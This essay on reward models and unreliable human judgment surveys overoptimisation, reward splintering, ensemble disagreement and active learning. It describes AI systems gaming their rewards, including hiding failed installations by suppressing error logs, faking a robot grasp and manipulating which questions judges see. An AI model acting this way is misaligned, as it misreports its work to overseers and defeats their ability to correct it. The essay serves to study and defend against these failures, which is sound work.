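# Unreliable human judgment in the novel states that strong optimisation reaches

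## Why value models disagree in unfamiliar states, and why the usual remedy is to ask people

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down exactly what they want a system to do, so they train it on people's judgments of its behaviour. For example, someone compares two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one. A program learns to predict such marks, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the program scores highly. The method depends on people recognising good behaviour when they see it, which they usually can when the behaviour is familiar. Strong optimisation, meaning a thorough search for whatever earns the highest score, tends to lead to unfamiliar situations, where the learned scores are little better than guesses. The obvious correction is to ask people again, but they have never been in those situations either.

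A *value model* is any learned or inferred representation of what people value that developers use to score an AI system's behaviour. The most common kind is the *reward model*, which developers train on human ratings or comparisons. The *policy* is the rule or trained model that determines the system's actions or outputs; in a chatbot, it is the language model. A *judge* is a person whose ratings, comparisons or answers train or correct a value model. A *novel state* is a situation unlike those that shaped both the value models and the judges' experience.

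### How a system learns from judges

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide it into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers sample outputs from the system and collect judgments on them, train a reward model to imitate those judgments, and then adjust the system so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. In practice, they repeat these steps several times or run them at the same time.

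*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a single judgment from a dataset called PRISM. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advises checking a recent source. The judge prefers the second answer, and anyone who doubts the judge can look up who the president is.

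To turn many such choices into a score, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a score 2 points higher gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Since the formula contains only the difference between two scores, we can learn only differences from the choices. Adding 100 to every score would leave the probability of every choice unchanged.

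Much of the method's appeal is that people can judge an outcome without knowing how to produce it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make the case for it as a research programme, assuming that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. A system that copies human demonstrations will struggle to do much better than the demonstrators, whereas one that only needs people to judge its results can surpass them. They hope for results like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which no human would have recommended. In Go, though, the rules eventually determine who has won. Most of what people value has no final score, so someone would have to decide whether a comparably strange move in business or medicine was brilliant or awful.

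### Two models that agree until it matters

An invented example shows how the trouble starts. Let x be the number of hours in a person's week that an AI assistant plans for them. Everyone who has used the assistant has let it plan between zero and two hours, and they have liked it. Two value models fit their reports:

r1 = x

r2 = x − 0.05x²

| Hours planned (x) | r1 | r2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
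| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | −40 | 80 |

Over the range that people know, the two models differ by at most 0.2 and rank all options in the same order. At forty hours, one model gives 40 and the other −40. If training raises r1 and nothing prevents the policy from planning forty hours, it will end up doing so.

More labels from the familiar range would do little to settle which model is right. When judges compare two hours with none, the formula above predicts that they choose two hours 88.1% of the time under r1 and 85.8% under r2. Even if their choices followed the formula exactly, it would take roughly 1,300 comparisons of that pair, on average, before the evidence favoured the true model by twenty to one. Real judges are less consistent. The studies that Casper and colleagues collect report agreement of only 63% to 77%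 among annotators or between annotators and researchers, which would make a gap of two percentage points hard to detect.

Even if the labels did favour r2, other models would still need to be ruled out. A third model, r3 = x − 0.05x² + 0.001x³, differs from r2 by at most 0.008 between zero and two hours, but gives 24 at forty hours. Separating r2 from r3 with the same pair would take about 770,000 comparisons, and there would always be another curve to rule out after r3. The problem extends beyond toy curves. Casper and colleagues list among the fundamental limits of RLHF the fact that many reward models can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data.

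Comparing forty hours with two would settle the choice between r1 and r2 almost at once, because the judge is practically certain to choose forty under r1 and two under r2. The most informative label by far is therefore for a comparison that involves a life nobody has lived.

Suppose that r2 measures what people actually want, but developers train on r1. As the policy plans more of the week, both scores rise at first. The real benefit peaks at ten hours, is gone by twenty, and then becomes harm, while the r1 score keeps rising. *Overoptimisation* means raising a value model's score past the point where what people actually want stops improving. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models: the proxy score keeps improving while actual quality stalls and eventually gets worse. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear case from Atari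 games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score on the reward model went up, but its score in the game collapsed.

r1 is a more realistic example of a flawed model than it looks. Leike and colleagues point out that modern neural networks typically extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so the estimated reward heads towards plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. A network that has learned that more is better over a short range may well keep predicting higher reward far beyond it. Optimisation favours unfamiliar states where the estimate is high, including those where it is high by mistake, which is why Casper and colleagues describe the area where the reward model is inaccurate as precisely where the policy will learn to go.

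To limit optimisation, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's outputs drift away from those of a reference model, commonly the system as it stood before this stage of training. Without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. But the penalty can also prevent real gains. In the example, a penalty strong enough to hold the assistant at two hours secures a benefit of 1.8, when ten hours would have brought 5. How strong the penalty should be depends on what lies in the unfamiliar region, which nobody knows.

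### The query-and-retrain loop

So developers ask. The *query-and-retrain loop* is the cycle of optimising, finding disagreement, asking judges, retraining the value model and optimising again:

1. Collect judgments on familiar cases and fit one or more value models to them.
2. Train the policy to raise the value model's score.
3. Look at the states that the policy now reaches or plans to reach, and find those on which well-fitting value models disagree.
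4. Ask judges about those states.
5. Add the answers to the data and retrain the value models.
6. Train the policy on the new scores, and go back to step 3.

Some developers skip the search for disagreement and simply collect new preference labels after a certain amount of policy training, which Casper and colleagues describe as the usual solution. If developers collect labels too often, they waste the information in the old ones, and if they wait too long, the policy reaches regions where the reward model is unreliable. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, suggests a more targeted approach in *Reward splintering for AI design*, in which an AI system asks for the information that best distinguishes between reward functions that all fit the data well but are hard to satisfy together.

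There are good reasons to keep asking people for feedback during training. Leike and colleagues argue that it lets the reward model adapt to the states the agent is actually visiting, and gives people a chance to notice and correct an exploit, which they cannot do if the model is frozen. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces overoptimisation to the same mismatch, because the reward model learns from the outputs of an early policy and then has to score those of a later one. The paper tests a remedy that needs no new labels, giving more weight to existing labels for outputs that most resemble the current policy's. This improved summaries and chatbot answers, but it could not help with the forty-hour week, where there were no labels to reweight. New answers from people can help there, though repeated retraining has brought diminishing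 gains in experiments.

The loop has a gap at step 4. Once judges have answered a question about forty hours, forty hours is in the value model's training data and is no longer novel to the model. But it is still novel to the judges, who have only read a description and perhaps watched a simulation. Leike and colleagues saw part of this difficulty when they considered asking people about states that the agent has never visited. They warned that generated videos of such states might miss important details or make no sense to a human viewer. They thought that descriptions in ordinary language might work better, much as people learn about bad outcomes from stories. That may be right, but whoever writes a description chooses what to include.

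### When familiar words stop fitting

Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* gives a reason to doubt the curves' implication that a correct number exists at x = 40 and that a well-informed person could report it. In the happiness surveys he discusses, Scandinavian countries come out on top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. A child learns the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family as against a prisoner in chronic pain. She cannot learn from these cases which of the measures the word refers to. Later she will still have an opinion on whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans, and another child who learned from the same cases may have the opposite one. The two would agree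 on nearly every everyday question, so they might never find out that they mean different things.

Alexander argues that morality works the same way, but with a wider split. He compares it to the train map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which line a passenger takes, since they all follow the same track. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But taken to the limit, he says, utilitarianism would fill the universe with drugged, blissful rats, and religion would have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Utilitarians and believers find each other's ideal appalling, just as the best outcome under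 r1 scores far below zero under r2.

The split also occurs within a single person, and this matters most for the loop. Alexander describes his own moral sense as an instruction to follow the Red Line and the Green Line together. Past the junction no train does that, and every destination feels wrong to him. A judge in this position may understand the question perfectly and still have nothing definite to report. Alexander limits the problem to people who, like him, think that morality depends on human moral concepts; someone who believes in moral facts independent of them can aim at those facts. This exemption is of little use to a developer, because even if such facts exist, the reward model learns from what judges say, and judges who learned their ethics where the lines run together have no obvious way to know the facts beyond that point.

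Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. In an interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he defines it as what happens when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. He compares this to physicists giving up the ether, the medium they once thought carried light. Not all the results they had built on it became false, but they had to carry those results over into a new framework. *Reward splintering for AI design* uses the term *reward splintering* for the case where the reward itself rests on such features. Several features defined the reward equally well in training, but they give different rewards in new situations.

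The essay's example is an AI system whose reward is a user's click on "I'm happy with that interaction". In the training data, people who click also smile, so it makes no practical difference which of the two the system treats as the reward. Then a smiling user leaves before the survey appears, and a bored one clicks at random. How the system should value these cases depends on whether the reward was the click, the smile, or something behind both. This is easy for a human judge, because most people would say the click mattered only as a sign of how the user felt.

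Armstrong designed another case to be hard to judge. Developers train an AI chief executive to raise a company's share price, using examples of good and bad decisions. It switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public is repelled, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. The AI planned this from the start, so that the shareholders would own the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen well and run their social media accounts with great success.

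The share price no longer tracks benefit to shareholders, since the price is zero and the shareholders have gained. That is unexpected, but a judge can try to weigh the value of the bears against the lost shares. It is also unclear whether making the bears is ethical, and this is harder to judge. Armstrong said he would need to think more and learn more about whether the bears suffer and whether they have preferences, and that he could decide either way.

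He thinks people can still extrapolate their values to such cases in "non-stupid" ways, although their conclusions may depend on which analogy comes to mind first or how they heard about the case. For example, they seldom decide that hacking the stock ticker is the right way to raise the share price. The claim is plausible, but it rests on everyday observation of people facing problems that nobody selected to defeat them. Image classifiers also do well on ordinary pictures, but they fail on pictures that someone has optimised to fool them. If human judgment has similar weak spots, a powerful search for outcomes that people approve of could find those weak spots. Unlike the classifiers, people can notice their own confusion and stop to reason, but a persuasive bad argument can still mislead them.

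Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of essays on AI systems that learn human values, denies in *Goodhart* that there is some indescribable paradise among the strange states where models of human preferences disagree. If he is right, AI systems would lose little by staying out of those states. Armstrong would answer that a capable system cannot stay out entirely, because ordinary actions have strange side effects. Suppose the cheapest company the system could set up would employ someone who then spends the salary on making the bears at home. The system could hire somebody else at a higher cost, but to decide whether that is worth the money, it would again have to judge the value of the bears.

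### Four ways an answer can fail

The developers could describe the teddy-bear plan to a panel of judges and retrain on the panel's answer. If the panel rejects the plan, that answer could be bad in four ways.

The judges may be mistaken about the facts. Perhaps they thought the bears were in constant pain when the bears feel nothing, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that people trained by rating flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping the object, and the raters could not tell that it wasn't.

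The wording may have swayed them. "Companions containing cultured human cells" and "half-conscious creatures made from human brains" could describe the same product, and a panel might accept one and refuse the other. Even the order in which judges see examples can shift their scores.

The system may have influenced the people being asked. In the story, the AI chief executive decides who meets the bears first and in what setting. A system that can predict how people will answer each of two questions can get the verdict it prefers by choosing which one to ask, without lying.

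Or the judges may have had no settled answer. They said no because the form required a yes or a no, and on another day half of them would have said yes. Better information can correct a factual mistake, but it may not help a judge who has no settled answer. Retraining the value model on these replies would then fit it to opinions that did not exist until someone asked for them, as if they were facts about what people want.

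## Finding the disagreement and choosing what to ask

Developers have to notice that a reward has splintered before they can ask judges about it. They don't start with two known curves like r1 and r2. Many different rewards would explain the judgments they have collected, and most of the differences between those rewards are harmless. Judges' time is best spent on the differences that would change how the system acts.

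### A measure of splintering

Armstrong proposes a measure built on this idea. Suppose people have labelled some situations with rewards, and let r be any reward function that might explain the labels. Each candidate r gets a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d(r, R) is the distance between the candidate and the recorded rewards R on the labelled situations, and c(r) is the candidate's complexity. A candidate that fits badly or needs a long description counts for little. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that the system could achieve by using the best policy for r. Armstrong's measure is then

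Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The sum on the left is the weighted total of the best results the system can get by pursuing each candidate reward separately. The term on the right is the best result a single policy can get on the weighted mixture of those rewards. A single policy can never do better than separate policies optimised for each candidate, so the gap is never negative. It is zero when one policy is best for every candidate. Once the gap passes some threshold, the system treats the reward as splintered.

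Suppose two candidates each have a weight of one half, and each one's best policy scores 10 on that candidate and 0 on the other. Using the best policy for each candidate gives an average score of ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. On the mixture, either of these policies scores 5, while a compromise policy that scores 6 on both candidates scores 6. The gap is 10 − 6 = 4. If a compromise scored 9.5 on both, the gap would be 0.5, and it would hardly matter which candidate was right.

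The same sum for the planning assistant, with r1 and r2 weighted equally, depends on how many hours the assistant is able to plan:

| Most hours it can plan | Average of the separate bests | Best on the mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 22.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

At ten hours the two scores already differ by 5, but the gap is zero because, up to that point, both models give the highest score to planning as many hours as possible. The gap opens only when the assistant can plan more than ten hours. Two models that are harmless in a weak system can therefore become dangerous in a stronger one without any change to the models or their data.

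One weakness of this method is how strongly the weights favour simplicity. Each extra unit of complexity divides a candidate's weight by about 2.7, so a candidate five units more complex than a rival that fits equally well gets less than 1% of the rival's weight. If r2 were that much more complex than r1, the gap at forty hours would fall from 12.5 to 0.3. What people want is probably complicated, so favouring simplicity this strongly could hide the disagreement that developers are looking for. The method is also hard to carry out, because nobody can list every reward function that fits the data, and computing m(r) means solving the whole planning problem again for each one.

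### Asking where an ensemble disagrees

A cheaper substitute is an *ensemble*, a handful of reward models that developers train on the same judgments from different random starting points. Where their predictions differ, the judgments do not determine the answer. Asking for labels where a model is least certain is an old machine-learning technique called uncertainty sampling. It is a form of *active learning*, in which the model selects which examples people label. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues were among those who applied active learning to people's preferences between pieces of behaviour.

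Methods of that period took their questions from things the agent had already done, so the agent had to do something disastrous, such as driving into a ditch, before anyone could label it as bad. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed asking about imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It uses that model to generate short imaginary sequences, has a user label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, retrains its reward models on the labels, and repeats. The agent acts only after the user is satisfied with what the reward models have learned.

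ReQueST picks its imaginary sequences with four *acquisition functions*, which are formulas for how useful a label would be. One of the test tasks was a car-racing game, where the four produced quite different driving:

| What the sequence maximises | Why ask about it | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in the ensemble | The label is likely to change the model | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
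| Predicted reward | The model may be wrong about what is good | Drove along the road and took a bend |
| Predicted badness | Unsafe examples are rare in ordinary data | Left the road as fast as possible |
| Distance from labelled examples | The data should cover more kinds of behaviour | Stood still |

ReQueST computes disagreement by measuring how far each member's prediction lies from the ensemble's average. Suppose two of four members are certain a step is good and the other two are certain it is unsafe. The average prediction is fifty-fifty, and the disagreement is one bit, the information in a coin toss. If all four members predict fifty-fifty, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. The measure therefore picks out questions on which the members' predictions differ and passes over those on which all members are equally uncertain.

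ReQueST also has a setting for how realistic the imaginary sequences must be. Users may not be able to tell what they are looking at if the sequences are too unrealistic, but requiring too much realism prevents the method from reaching the strange cases it was built to find. Realistic sequences worked best in the racing game, while a navigation task needed unrealistic ones.

In that navigation task, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained from the lower left corner, near the goal, and Reddy and colleagues then tested it from the upper right corner, near the trap. In the first examples, positions on the way to the goal were neutral and positions inside it were good, so the reward model extrapolated that positions further up and to the right would be better still, much as r1 does with hours. ReQueST searched for high predicted reward and went straight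 to the far corner. The user labelled it neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

ReQueST ended up recognising every unsafe state. Its agent never entered the trap, while agents trained on real behaviour failed 75% of the time. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows the ReQueST agent reaching the goal less reliably, in roughly 60% to 80% of trials. ReQueST's advantage depended on the change of starting point. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than methods that used real behaviour, and sometimes worse. Dropping the disagreement questions hurt performance in navigation and in a third task, recognising handwritten digits. In the racing game, dropping the questions about predicted badness hurt most.

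The users in all three tasks were simulated by programs that looked up the correct label, so they knew as much about the trap as about the ground near the start. Reddy and colleagues say they assume the user knows the rewards and the unsafe states, so the only difficulty is the effort of answering questions. Their introduction uses the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a train so that it harms one person instead of several, as an example of the kind of case ReQueST should find. The problem is a good way to separate two value models, but people who face it, unlike the simulated users, often don't know what to say.

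*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used real people and found that they can label generated video well enough to train an agent on. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena in which an agent had to collect apples. In one version, the agent also had to avoid falling off the edge. The system learned to generate video of the arena, and contractors labelled the generated clips by drawing a curve of how good each moment was. In the version with the edge, the agent trained this way had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events than one trained with a standard method, and it ate two of the three apples on average.

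The study by Rahtz and colleagues provides little evidence about labels for unfamiliar values. A single contractor drew the curves in each of the two rounds, and the instructions already specified what was good: the curve should rise as the agent approached an apple and turn negative near the edge. Rahtz and colleagues also chose the second round of clips by high or low predicted reward rather than by ensemble disagreement. Their one assumption about the human, which they state explicitly, is that a person can recognise when a sequence contains an unsafe state or is heading for one. Most people can do that with a cliff, but it is harder with the teddy bears.

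### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble exposes a mistake only if some of its members don't make it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how often that holds. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. On held-out judgments like those they were trained on, the 25 reward models performed almost identically. At the largest of three sizes, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

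The reward models began to disagree once the researchers used them to select or train outputs. Given 16 candidate answers or summaries, two reward models built on different language models gave their top scores to different candidates more than half the time. Training a policy against one of them lowered the agreement further. This is encouraging for the loop, which needs models that agree on familiar cases and disagree on the cases that optimisation reaches. But reward models built on the same language model overrated the outputs that the others scored highest, so an ensemble that varies only the last stage of training, which takes less compute to make, will miss some of the disagreement.

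Even in the more varied ensembles, all the members shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the combined score of five reward models, a common way of making training more cautious. In the original data, about 8% of chatbot answers were in list form, among both the answers judges preferred and those they rejected. After training, roughly 50% were. Summaries doubled in length, although judges had preferred only slightly longer ones. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries short and removed their numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so a search for disagreement would not have flagged any of the changes for a judge.

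The planning assistant example shows how this can happen. Suppose five networks all learn that more planned hours are better, with slopes of 0.98, 0.99, 1, 1.01 and 1.02. At forty hours their scores range from 39.2 to 40.8, a spread of 1.6. If r2 is what people want, the true value is −40, and all five are wrong by about 80. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly explain their results by saying that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

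An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward model can also mislead the people checking the system. Eisenstein and colleagues first graded their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same judgments. When they used a separate language model that had not been trained on those judgments, they found more cases in which further training made the outputs worse.

Later work has looked for ways to vary reward models that take less compute or work better. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews reward models that share one network but have several scoring heads, models that average the parameters of differently trained networks, and models that route each input to specialised sub-networks. These may well reduce errors that come from a particular network or training run, but they can't expose a mistake that the judges made consistently, because every version learns from the same labels.

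As well as disagreement, developers could measure how far a case lies from anything the judges have labelled, which Eisenstein and colleagues recommend as a direction for research. This would flag the forty-hour week however closely the five networks agreed about it. The drawback is that it would also flag everything else unfamiliar, most of it unimportant. ReQueST's fourth acquisition function is a crude version of this measure. In the racing game, the stationary car counted as novel only because the labelled examples mostly showed cars moving. In the digit task, novelty questions helped at first and then became repetitive. Developers would therefore still need something like Armstrong's gap to decide which unfamiliar cases could change what the system does.

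### Why informative questions are often hard

If the search finds more questions than the judges have time for, asking the most informative ones first can go wrong, because people may be unable to answer them reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate. The robot starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. The question that would rule out the most possibilities splits this range in half, so the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, two speeds that no user can tell apart.

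Volume removal, the method they criticise, does even worse when taken literally. It rewards questions whose answer the robot can't predict. A user asked to choose between two copies of the same video will pick either one with a probability of one half, whatever they want from the robot, so this question gets the highest possible score even though the answer teaches the robot nothing.

Their alternative is to maximise *information gain*, which they write as a difference:

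information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the human's uncertainty about the answer.

Two identical videos score 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A question scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit when half the candidate rewards make the first option nearly certain and the other half make the second nearly certain, because the robot can't predict the answer but the user, who knows what they want, can give it easily. Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm, asking each person 15 questions from each method. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

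This accounts for questions that are hard because the options are nearly equal, but not for those that are hard because nobody has lived through the options. The choice between two and forty planned hours, which separates r1 from r2, scores almost a full bit, so the formula counts it as one of the easiest questions anyone could ask. The calculation takes the judge's confidence from the value models, and neither model allows for a judge who can't imagine the life in question.

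Under r2, forty hours scores about 42 points less than two hours. If the judge privately tosses a coin and answers "forty", a system that started with even odds will now favour r1 by more than a billion billion to one. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the human. Their participants also had an advantage that judges of novel states lack, because the tasks were ordinary and each person began by ranking the relevant features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers.

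Splintering also makes questions harder to judge in another way, because value models tend to disagree where the reasons behind people's judgments conflict. Armstrong imagines an AI system that is both a police officer and a social worker. Its training data include cases where it enforced the law and cases where it made someone happy, but none where it had to choose between the two. Only such a choice can show how much weight each should have, but a judge is also most likely to be torn over it. (The system may sometimes resolve the conflict by itself, for example by learning that its programmers' approval was the basis for both rewards.) A search for disagreement is therefore partly a search for dilemmas, even when the system is not choosing questions to get particular answers.

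### Active learning on moral questions

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examine whether active learning still helps when the questions are dilemmas. Their running example is choosing which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years for a transplant. Patient B works 30 hours, has no dependents and has waited one year. Each would gain 25 years of life. Boerstler and colleagues used similar comparisons in a study and found that people answered repeated pairs less consistently when they considered the pair difficult.

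Keswani and colleagues ran simulations to see how such instability affects a learner that chooses its own questions. Most of their artificial judges scored each option by adding up weighted features. Two active methods and one that asked random questions each had up to 50 comparisons to learn a judge's weights. The researchers tested the results on 1,000 new comparisons. With stable judges, the active methods learned faster, as expected.

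How much of that advantage remained depended on the kind of instability. In one simulation, the judge had fixed values but made random errors when comparing the totals. The better active method, which looks for questions where plausible models of the judge predict different answers, still beat random questions even when the errors were large. In another simulation, the judge's values varied from question to question, and the active methods beat random questions only when the variation was small. Otherwise they did about as well as random questions. A person deciding about forty planned hours or half-conscious bears, who thinks of a different consideration each time, seems closer to the judge with shifting values than to the one who makes random errors.

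The active methods could also do worse than random questions when a judge weighing ten features changed values after 20 or 30 comparisons. The active learner had based its later questions on answers that no longer held, and in several of these runs it had not overtaken random questioning by the fiftieth comparison. With only five features, the better active method usually recovered. If the judge used if-then rules, or information the learner didn't have, the active methods again lost most or all of their advantage, because they chose the most informative questions under the wrong family of models.

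In one of the changes that Keswani and colleagues simulated, judges get tired of weighing everything and start to decide by their single most important feature. The questions themselves could plausibly cause this change. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, a survey on kidney allocation, found in pilot interviews that many people felt uncomfortable deciding who should get a transplant. The survey kept its choices simple, partly because many kidney patients suffer from fatigue and partly because there is evidence that complicated choices push people towards simplifying shortcuts. An active learner that keeps sending judges dilemmas could lead them to take such a shortcut and then record it as a value.

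All of this evidence comes from artificial judges, and Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which real people answer both active and random questions. They also suggest that a developer could discard a judge's first few answers, give recent answers more weight, or let the learner consider several families of models at once. The right repair depends on what is going wrong. Discarding early answers helps if the judge is still settling into a view, but does nothing if the judge's values shift with every question. Developers would therefore have to know which kind of judge they had before they could choose the questions well.

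## Checking whether the judges understand what they are judging

Judges with stable values can still give a wrong answer if they misread the situation. The people who rewarded the simulated robot hand for seeming to grasp a ball knew what grasping was. A second camera would probably have changed their ratings but not what they wanted.

### What the judge sees and what the judge believes

A judge who sees only part of what the system did is rating under *partial observability*. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when developers train on such ratings as if the judge had seen everything. In their model, the system passes through a sequence of states s, the judge sees observations o, and the judge forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that each possible sequence s′ lies behind those observations. If G(s′) is how much the judge values a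 sequence, standard training learns

learned value of s = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′),

where the sum runs over every sequence that the judge thinks might have happened. This is the value of what the judge believes took place, so a policy trained on it will make its record look as good as possible.

Their main example is an AI assistant that installs software while the judge reads the log. The assistant first installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics chips. It can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. A visible failure leaves the user 5 points worse off than stopping there. A hidden failure leaves the user 5 + r points worse off, because nobody knows that there is anything to repair. If the judge sees a clean log and suspects a hidden failure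 with probability p, the judge expects a loss of p(5 + r), and the assistant does better by hiding failures whenever that is less than 5.

Suppose r is 5. A judge who thinks there is a 20% chance that a clean log hides a failure scores the clean log at −2 and a visible error at −5. Training therefore favours hiding errors, even though a hidden failure is really worth −10. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it relative to another policy if the judge overestimates it by more on average and rates it at least as highly. The definition does not require any intent to deceive.

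More suspicious judges don't fully solve the problem. At 60% suspicion, the clean log scores −6, so hiding a failure now scores worse than showing it. But an assistant that honestly stops after installing the driver leaves the same clean log. If CUDA is so likely to fail that stopping is the right decision, training will now push the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, because even a visible failure scores better than a clean log. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up real value so that the judge underestimates it less. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant produces a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that an installation worked.

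Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and training selects a policy that is not truly the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best one. The proof already assumes unlimited comparisons from judges who weigh their beliefs sensibly, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not prevent these failures.

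If developers know what the judge believes (B), they can sometimes work backwards from the ratings to the values behind them. In the example with the long log, this recovers everything they need, and small mistakes about B cause only small mistakes in the result. It fails in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two cases. If the judge thinks the cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other would leave every rating unchanged. A system that learned the wrong pair of values could go back to hiding its errors.

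### Modelling the judge's beliefs

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) supposes that people watching a robot hand think in features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball, because nobody assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of joint positions. In this model, a judge's rating is the sum, over all features, of how strongly the judge believes each feature is present times how much the judge values it. If developers know that the judge thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only hovering, they can take the good rating as evidence that grasping is good, and they needn't reward hovering.

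The approach also covers a judge who sees everything but can't interpret it. For example, someone may read every line of a proof and still not be able to tell whether it is correct. Better cameras wouldn't help in that case, but a model of what the reader believes about the proof might.

However, the theory works only if developers know which features the judge thinks in, which features each behaviour really has, and which ones the judge will believe it has. Even then, the values are fully determined only if the judge's beliefs, across all the observations, cover the combinations of features that can occur. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a complete list of the features a person thinks in. They suggest using a large pretrained AI model to build a belief model broad enough to include the judge's real one, but the proposal is preliminary and not backed by an experiment.

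In a novel state, it is hardest to know which features the behaviour really has. With the robot hand, a developer can read the ball's position from the simulator, but there is no comparable way to measure whether Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears suffer. A developer can still use the basic idea without any mathematics by asking judges what they think happened before asking whether they like it. Asking "Is the ball in the hand?" would have quickly exposed the robot hand's failure, but someone had to suspect a problem to think of the question.

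### Ratings that contain a forecast

A judge who understands everything on the screen may still be rating something that isn't shown. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), by Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, describes an agent that can make a safe move or a risky one. The safe move leads to a return of 0, and the risky move leads to a place where the agent can go on to win or lose. The judge sees a short clip of each move, and neither clip shows what happens afterwards.

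Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and the safe move 0. If the agent loses with probability q after the risky move, that move is worth 1 − 2q, which is less than the safe move once q passes one half. A judge who expects the agent to play perfectly will value the risky move at 1 and choose it. If the agent in fact loses 70% of the time, training on that choice brings an average of −0.4 instead of 0. A judge who is too pessimistic makes the opposite mistake, and choosing the safe move for an agent that would lose only 10% of the time gives up an average of 0.8.

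Dandekar and colleagues bound the loss from a judge's error in a simple case with noiseless labels. If the judge is wrong by δ about the value of one action, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in value, where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before it. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 could reduce the policy's value by up to 10.

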